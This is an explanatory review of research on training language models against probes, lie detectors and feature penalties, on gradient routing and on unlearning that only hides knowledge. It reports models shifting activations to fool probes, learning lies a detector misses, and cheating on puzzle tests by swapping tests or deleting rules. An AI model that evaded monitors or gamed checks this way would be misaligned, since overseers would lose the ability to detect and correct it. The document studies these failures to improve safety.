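Suppose a linear probe gives each token the score $z = w^\top h + b$ and flags it if $z$ is above zero. Harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. Training the model to lower $z$ might make it write fewer harmful answers. It might also shift every activation backwards along $w$. If the shift lowers every score by 3.5, harmful answers average −1.5 and harmless ones −5.5, so the probe flags almost nothing even though the model may be writing exactly what it wrote before.

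A uniform shift doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. A developer who kept the old threshold would conclude that the model had become safe, even though a new threshold would catch as many harmful answers as before.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, found almost exactly this kind of shift and tested whether refitting the probe during training prevents it.

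### One training step

The researchers wanted to make badly behaved models safer using only probes. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused because its refusal direction had been erased ("abliteration"). For honesty, they used Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model. They fitted the first harmfulness probe to layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset.

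At each step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. These answers are on-policy completions, meaning that the model wrote them in its current state. The probe scores every token of every answer, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \max(0,\,1+z_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of scored tokens. The first term is a hinge penalty. A token with a score of 0.4 gets a penalty of 1.4. A token with a score of −1.2 gets max(0, −0.2), which is 0. If an answer consisted of just these two tokens, its average penalty would be 0.7, and only the first token would affect the weights. A token with a score of −0.3 still gets a penalty of 0.7, although the probe already counts it as harmless, because the penalty only disappears below −1.

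The second term, the KL anchor, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary instructions and answers. Without it, a model could presumably avoid the penalty by answering everything with nonsense. The weight $\beta$ was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones.

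In the "updated" version, the researchers then fit the probe for another 2,000 steps on the changed model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled answers. They repeat the whole cycle up to 50 times. In the "frozen" version, the probe never changes.

Refitting the probe prevents the model from lowering its penalty simply by shifting all its activations, because the activations for the labelled answers shift too and the probe's boundary moves with them. To lower the penalty, the model must either write text whose activations resemble those of harmless answers or change how it represents its own text relative to the labelled answers, which is presumably harder.

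They also trained against groups of 16 probes. A token counts as harmless only if all 16 probes classify it as harmless, and each probe adds a penalty unless the token clears its boundary by the full margin. Some versions first passed the activations through a nonlinear layer, which allows curved boundaries.

### Effects on behaviour

StrongREJECT measured harmfulness by scoring answers from 0 to 1 on how much usable help they gave with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. Activations for harmful and harmless text had moved across the probes' boundary together. With updated probes, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, and harmfulness fell sharply.

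The table shows StrongREJECT scores for versions of Llama on 40 held-out requests. One attack adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, and another begins the model's answer with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Plain request | Optimized string | Answer started for the model |
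|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed (starting point) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Trained against one frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Trained against one updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained against 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DPO with 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Original model with normal safety training | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The results in the last column are the most impressive, because normal safety training largely fails there. The optimized string is a poor test because it made the starting model less harmful than a plain request did. On Mistral, plain requests scored 0.73 before training, 0.06 after training against one updated probe, and 0.01 after training against the group of probes.

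To test honesty, the researchers used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says in a neutral setting. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear group and 0.75 with a linear group. In response to a prompt for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the retrained one said the animal was real and listed fossils. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose which stage of training to report. For harmfulness, they chose the stage using one set of prompts and tested it on another.

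Scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original models', but the harmfulness training had a drawback that those benchmarks don't measure. A probe penalizes bad answers without specifying a good one, and the selected models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. One response to a request for fake product reviews counted upwards from 1 until it ran out of space. StrongREJECT scores such answers as safe, but a user whose question was misunderstood would get no explanation. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

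The safety was also fragile. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's score only rose from 0.11 to 0.12. The fine-tuning may have overridden the small adapter, but nobody has tested this. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could lose the protection by accident. Abliteration raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but barely affected the retrained models, presumably because they hardly used refusals.

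No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat this defence. The researchers acknowledge that earlier attackers got past similar defences once they optimized against them.

### Whether the state can still be measured

If training against a probe destroyed the information it detects, the developer would lose a way to audit the model. To check for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, all within 0.03 of the original models'.

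New probes did equally well on the models trained against frozen probes, even though those models were still much more harmful. A high AUROC after training is therefore no evidence that the behaviour improved.

The near-perfect result for dishonesty also applies mainly to the kind of lie in the training data, where instructions tell the model to deceive. On MASK examples, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training. Training did little harm to monitoring there, but monitoring was already weak.

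In one of the retrained Llama's recipes, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. The scores could equally be a false alarm caused by vocabulary, like those Wang and colleagues found for questions about killing a Python process. Matched pairs and a text-only baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

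### Probe scores as rewards

The method above sends gradients through the probe, so training can compute exactly which change in the activations would lower the score. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by using the score only as a reward for the model's answers. If the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processes those answers, a change in the trained model's activations can raise the reward only by changing the text, but the new text may still be a lie.

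In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to a question about facts in the prompt, and trained a lie detector on 5% of them. They then simulated reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained a second model to predict these preferences and used its predictions as the reward.

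Suppose the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, regardless of their wording. A model that always lies then earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is more than the 1 point for honesty only if $t$ is below one third. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, models lied in over 85% of replies even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the dataset. They shifted away from lying only at a detection rate of roughly 70 to 75%. Below that rate, lies caught as often as those in the dataset would have earned less than honesty, so the models had learned wordings that the detector missed.

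Three things made honesty more likely:

- **A better detector.** A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies ended up lying 8% of the time. With one that caught 57%, it lied 93% of the time.
- **Less exploration.** DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model never gets to try out new wordings on the reward. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.
- **A stronger KL anchor.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong anchor brought deception close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed one stilted template.

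Many of the evasive lies still scored higher than true statements, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Their dataset has no measure of how useful an answer is, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy returned to the problem in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which uses deception probes in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarizes the two studies as showing that probe feedback can teach a model to evade detection instead of behaving better, and that the outcome depends on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularization.

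Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, running on a frozen copy of the original model, grade the retractions and corrections, and these grades provide most of the reward. The original model also judges whether the text is legible and on topic, which makes it harder to earn the reward with nonsense.

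The whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of this came from changes in what the retrained model writes unaided. About 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring, the original model got about 25 points of the benefit from in-text correction. Most of the reduction therefore came from monitoring, which doesn't require retraining.

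The retrained model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. The reward probes worked as well on its activations as on the original model's, although training had optimized against their scores. Over the first 300 steps, computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent errors it makes would not show up in the results. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could still lead to evasion.

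*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of this work, attributes the success to the frozen copy, which keeps gradients from flowing through the probes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations and their models still evaded it. A more likely explanation is the difference in incentives. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. In Prasad and colleagues' system, a false correction was rewarded only when the probe made a mistake, and a plain retraction was an easy alternative.

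A reading can also be a bad target even when the model isn't evading it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes features in a robot-control model that were associated with success in a small pilot. Selecting actions that scored much higher on these features didn't make the robot succeed more often.

### Steering during fine-tuning

A developer can interfere with a measured direction while the model learns from other data, instead of rewarding or penalizing a reading. This is useful when the model would learn something valuable from the data along with an unwanted trait.

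A persona vector is the mean difference between activations for replies that show a trait and replies that don't. Researchers can produce one automatically from a description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v \quad\text{during training}, \qquad \tilde h = h \quad\text{in use}.$$

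Adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning to be evil. Fine-tuning on malicious answers normally pushes the activations towards "evil", since that helps the model predict those answers. If the added vector has already moved the activations further than the answers require, training pushes them back. The developer then removes the vector, leaving a model that has learned less of the trait or none of it.

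Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 7B in *Shifting the Gradient*. Fine-tuning on extremely malicious answers raised the model's "evil" score to 91.7 out of 100, but only to 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder data, the score was 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. As expected, the added vector reversed the training signal along the "evil" direction. Forcing that part of the signal to be positive or negative changed how much of the trait the model learned. Removing that part weakened the defence but did not eliminate it, so the explanation is incomplete.

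The choice of direction mattered a great deal. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. This is good evidence that the developer has to measure the right state before using this method.

Inoculation prompting, however, gave similar protection without measuring any internal state. It adds an instruction to be evil during training and removes it afterwards, and it reduced the score on the extreme data to 31.6. Preventative steering was much better at removing a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on the extreme data, steering lowered its final score by 61 points and inoculation prompting by less than 1. They rotated among three inoculation prompts in that test. A single fixed prompt did better, but still far worse than steering.

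Both methods can also block useful learning. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, an undefended model wrote in capitals 99.4% of the time. Steering at the standard strength reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger steering that nearly eliminated the trait also mostly prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

Preventative steering can affect other states more than the one it targets. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of false claims while adding a vector for hallucination. At full strength, the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above, so the intervention mostly failed to prevent the trait. But the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 91.2% to 6.3% on the 14B version and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the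 false claims seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have counteracted that.

This side effect was welcome, but others weren't. With a sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5 14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while another benchmark showed no net change. General knowledge and coherence stayed roughly constant, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

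### Removing or blocking a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes an unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains, with the same projection that amnesic probing uses as a test. The model can't use the direction to fit the data, which pushes training toward a solution that doesn't rely on it. The developer restores the direction afterwards.

A related method targets emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. To prevent this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked specific features instead of removing a direction. They first let fine-tuning misalign a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and found the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most. They kept only features that passed two causal tests: steering with the feature made the original model misbehave,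 and steering against it made the misaligned copy behave better. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty whenever one of these features moved past its original strength in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{original}}\big)^2 .$$

If the original strength is 2, a new strength of 5 gets a penalty of 9, while a new strength of 1 gets none.

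This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The result is more impressive because the narrow task was itself to give bad advice, so the model had to learn a bad habit without generalizing it. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, the misalignment came back. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun using other features or layers.

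This is the best support among these methods for the claim that measurement must precede redesign, because the features had passed causal tests and blocking them worked. It also shows the limits of measuring only once, since further training made an initially correct measurement incomplete.

### The dispute over training on internals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". He worries that if developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds an unwanted internal state, the model may learn to represent the same state in a form that the detector misses. The model would then be no safer, and the detector would no longer work. In this view, developers should keep these signals out of training so that they can serve as an independent test.

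Goodfire, where Prasad and several of his colleagues work, takes the opposite side. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and start again. With "intentional design", developers would instead examine what a model is about to learn from each example and select only the useful parts. If the training data consist of mathematics explained in pirate language, they could have the model learn the mathematics but not the pirate language.

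The essay accepts much of the case against crude versions, including that a model will learn to fool a probe if gradients flow through it. It also says that deleting the pirate direction from each update eventually fails, because the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop": an intervention should give training an acceptable route instead of opposing what the model learns from the data. To preserve an independent test, the essay suggests training with interpretability tools that need little compute and auditing with more compute-intensive ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents. It acknowledges that tools with shared assumptions could fail together, and that such proposals need extensive testing before use on the most advanced models.

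In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, one critic replies that selecting parts of an update would only help if developers could interpret all of them correctly, because otherwise the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. Another participant offers a partial defence, pointing out that people feel distress when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering. Something in the brain therefore seems to turn an internal state into a reward, yet compassion usually survives decades of learning. On this view, some designs could be safe and others terrible, but nobody yet has a theory that distinguishes them.

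Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy, and that experiments should settle whether internal proxies are worse than behavioural ones. He expects training that uses a model's internals to be most effective when it shapes how the model generalizes. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which he worked on, does this, and he says it seems to work to some extent. In such cases, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning an acceptable alternative. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the test that critics want to protect.

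Critics answer that the burden of proof is likely to fall, wrongly, on those who object to a technique. If it appears to solve a commercial problem such as reward hacking, companies may adopt it unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda thinks such methods would be hard enough to add to the most advanced training runs that companies wouldn't use them casually, but others who know these systems estimate that adding them would take a few days.

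The experiments do show that training against a probe can produce evasion, but doesn't always. Evasion occurred with frozen probes and with Cundy and Gleave's weaker detectors, while updated probes and Prasad and colleagues' rewards both changed behaviour.

Researchers disagree about refitting probes during training. Nanda worries more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because repeated refitting might eventually teach a model to represent a concept in a way that no probe can read. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, training against a frozen probe led to evasion, while training against a refitted one improved behaviour, and linear probes still worked afterwards. But when the researchers replaced the probe with a newly trained one after every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers. The runs lasted at most 50 steps, so Nanda's concern could still prove right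 in longer ones.

The argument about independent tests remains mostly open. A new linear probe is the same type of tool as the one used in training, and here it learned from the same kind of labelled data. A stronger test would train a model against probes and then audit it with a different kind of tool, such as a natural language autoencoder. The test would also need a model with a secret goal that it could keep by looking honest to a probe. The models in these experiments had no such goal. They complied with harmful requests because they had never learned to refuse or because researchers had removed their refusals, lied because a prompt or a reward encouraged it, or made factual mistakes.

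## Changing internal pathways without measuring them first

Every method in the previous section needed a probe, a direction or a feature before it could change the model. Other methods change a network's internals without one. If they work, the strongest version of the disputed claim, that a redesign cannot succeed without a validated measurement first, is false.

### Choosing where a capability is stored

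During training, each weight moves according to its gradient, a number that indicates how changing the weight would affect the error on the current example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on what the example is about. In the simplest version, a developer reserves a small group of weights $\theta_F$ for an unwanted capability and labels the examples that teach it. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, a labelled example $x$ produces the update

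$$\Delta\theta_F = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \Delta\theta_R = 0,$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for all the other weights. Unlabelled examples update both groups. After training, the developer deletes $\theta_F$, and the capability should go with it.

Labels always miss some examples, so the method depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the model's output is $f + r$, where $f$ comes from the reserved weights and $r$ from the rest. If labelled examples have already raised $f$ to 0.9, the error on an unlabelled example is only 0.1. If both groups learn equally fast, $r$ then rises from 0 to 0.05, which is the output that remains after the reserved weights are deleted. Without any labels, $f$ and $r$ would each have reached 0.5, and deleting the reserved weights would have left half of the capability.

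In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the token "California" to the first number of the residual stream in the middle layers. Related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although the researchers hadn't routed them, and increasing the number made the model write about California. Because the researchers had chosen where training would put the concept, they didn't have to search the trained model for a direction that represented it, as researchers usually do.

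Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. This raised the loss on ordinary web text more than on virology text (by 1.94 compared with 1.69), so the model had clearly been using the neurons for much more than virology. A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology documents to see how much of its virology ability returned. Its loss on virology text stayed 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text.

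The model assigned about 17% less probability to the correct next token on virology text and 3% less on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, which is evidence for absorption. But a 17% drop falls far short of removing a dangerous capability. Cloud and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on which data they route, where they route it and how strongly.

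### Later versions of gradient routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the weights of these heads and neurons. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off during training so that the model would learn to work without them.

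They compared this with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of training, and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a finished model's activations for unwanted text. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost any. The RMU model needed 50 steps and the routed model needed 350. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 steps when the filter removed only biology articles, and 350 when it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Routing therefore resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did, while keeping some of the related knowledge that filter discards. Part of this resistance may reflect a weaker model overall, since routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

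Another experiment tested removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all the models were tiny by commercial standards.

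*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the method to several removable modules. Each layer has a large core MLP and smaller ones for particular subjects, and the label on the data determines which of them learn. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Since each of the four can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The tests covered seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which makes them better evidence about scale than the earlier studies. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at all seven sizes, and the gap between "on" and "off" widened with size.

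Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model. The tests measured next-token prediction instead of performance on real tasks. Some dangerous capabilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model without the dangerous knowledge could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt.

### Routing bad behaviour

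Bad behaviour is harder to label than biology articles, because a monitor will miss some of it and the model may learn to exploit the gaps, as with Cundy and Gleave's lie detectors. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with a method called GRAFT, which adds two groups of new neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flags an answer, only the second group learns from it. The flag doesn't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor.

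Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, or by deleting the rule that it may use each number only once. The monitor detected only the first trick. When they penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using that trick but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers, none of which the monitor flagged.

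During training with GRAFT, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the second group of neurons brought all cheating close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers deleted the neurons without having routed anything to them, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

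The researchers also tried preventative steering with a measured direction, the mean difference between cheating and honest answers. This reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT, which needed only an unreliable monitor of the model's answers. The comparison counts against the strong claim, although Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail, and steering with a better direction might have done as well as GRAFT.

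In a larger test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. They then instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never cheated, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on roughly 30% of them. With only 99 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the result comes from a single training run. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced similarly low rates of cheating.

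Nobody yet knows exactly why GRAFT works. In Shilov and colleagues' small models, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, as absorption predicts, but Ward and colleagues saw no clear separation. In the puzzle experiment, a simpler explanation is that once a model earned full reward with one trick, training put little pressure on it to find another. GRAFT can fail if the neurons that learn from detected cheating aren't also responsible for undetected cheating. It can also delete useful skills that end up in the group being removed.

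### Pushing activations off course

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change a finished model. The developer collects harmful answers and harmless ones, and trains the model so that its activations on the harmful ones no longer resemble what they were before. If $h$ is the old activation and $\tilde h$ the new one, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|\tilde h_{\text{harmless}}-h_{\text{harmless}}\| + \beta\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(\tilde h_{\text{harmful}},h_{\text{harmful}})\big).$$

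The first term keeps activations for harmless inputs close to their original values. The second term is largest when the new activation for a harmful input points in the same direction as the original, and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. This doesn't require finding a "harmfulness" direction, because each harmful activation only has to turn away from its own original direction. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, it tends to become incoherent.

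Circuit breakers reduced compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% in Mistral 7B and 90% in Llama 3 8B across a range of attacks, with little loss of general ability. But later in 2024, human testers who spread their requests over several turns got past the circuit breakers more than 70% of the time. The original tests had relied mainly on automated attacks, most of which used a single message.

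Latent adversarial training, which several groups developed in the same period, prepares a model for disturbances instead of prescribing where its activations should go. At each step, an optimizer searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model behave as badly as possible, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(h+\delta),\,y\big).$$

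Here $y$ is the desired answer, $f_\theta$ is the rest of the network and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. A developer can use this method without knowing which prompt would cause the failure. In 2024, researchers used a version of it to remove planted backdoors without knowing the triggers. It also made models more resistant to jailbreaks than an older form of adversarial training did, with far less computation. But the multi-turn attacks that defeated circuit breakers also worked against it, so training against small disturbances evidently didn't cover all the ways a conversation can change the activations.

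Changing activations without measuring them first can also change other behaviours unintentionally. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies representation misdirection, the family of unlearning methods that includes RMU, and finds that it can elicit side behaviours and capabilities. The study tests truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, among others. A developer who checked only whether the hazardous knowledge was removed would miss such changes.

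### Building in structure before training

A developer can also constrain a network before training, when it has nothing inside to measure yet. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, force the computation through concepts named in advance. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays might have to estimate features such as bone spurs and base the grade only on those estimates. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and see the grade change. The designers need to know which concepts matter and have labels for each one.

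Named concepts still need checking afterwards, because the architecture guarantees only that information passes through the concept scores, not what those scores mean. In 2021, researchers found that the scores can carry extra information that helps the final prediction, so a score labelled "bone spur" may partly encode something else.

Sparse networks require less prior knowledge. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and therefore easier to trace. But the sparse models needed at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, which rules them out for the largest systems for now.

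Ordinary design changes may have produced some of the same benefit by accident. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes intended only to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The network's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about networks in general.

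A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Readable neurons therefore don't guarantee a short explanation of what the model is doing. Cammarata's image-network result still counts against the strong claim, because the designers seem to have made all the pathways easier to read without trying to redesign any particular one.

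### Hidden or removed

A model that scores low on hazardous questions may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, so the models must still have contained most of the information.

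Changing the questions can also reveal the problem. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten information, but different questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a recovery rate of up to 84.3% of tests, which is a worst-case figure and poor evidence of the typical rate.

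In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Shone and Dunlap tested the models on questions from WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,987 items. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before.

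The probability test measures only outputs. To find out how the methods lowered the scores, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and followed the answer through the layers. They found two patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and scrambles the later computation. In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and the last layers suppress it. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test tended to show the first pattern.

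Shone and Dunlap then tested these explanations by intervening on the parts identified as responsible, which restored suppressed answers. With two of the methods, the models ranked the right answer first on only 32 to 47% of questions, which could easily be mistaken for partial forgetting. The internal tests raised that to between 72 and 84%. The probability test alone would therefore have underestimated how much knowledge these models retained.

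Weaknesses in the benchmark affect what counts as failure. *SHRED* (2026) looked for keywords from the correct answers in the texts that models are supposed to forget. It found a match for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget all of those texts and still know many of the answers from elsewhere. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled questions tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. For the model it used, ideal unlearning would leave a score of about 30%, so 25% is worse than ideal.

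These problems can explain why some knowledge survives, but not why answers return when researchers undo a disturbance. If anything, they fit that finding, because a method that lowers the score to chance even on harmless questions and on facts that were never in the texts is probably suppressing a whole topic.

These findings all concern methods that alter a finished model. The study does not show that gradient routing hides knowledge in the same way, and the slow relearning of routed models is some evidence that it doesn't. But researchers have judged these models mainly by their loss and how fast they relearn, so an inspection like Shone and Dunlap's would be a useful further test.

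The same comparison of neurons also helped an AI auditor find planted behaviours, according to 凤凰网. The auditor examined 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as talking about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. It identified the behaviour 40% of the time from outputs alone, 61% when it could also steer along the main directions of change, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well. Since the same AI model served as auditor and judge, the improvement is more reliable than the exact rates.

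### When measuring first still helps

Trained models already have pathways for the unwanted knowledge, and further training often disables them without removing them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures first. It splits the vectors written by MLP neurons into interpretable features, identifies those related to a concept and deletes them from the weights. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the erased concept fell to as low as 7.7%. This was only a modest improvement over earlier methods, but the edits were up to 31% more specific and up to 38% more robust.

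However, measuring activations isn't always the best way to find a target. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) tried deleting the neurons that were most active on unwanted text and least active on other text. Choosing individual weights by the activity on both sides of them worked much better, and ordinary gradients were better still at locating the right places. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to edit a fact need not be where it is visible.

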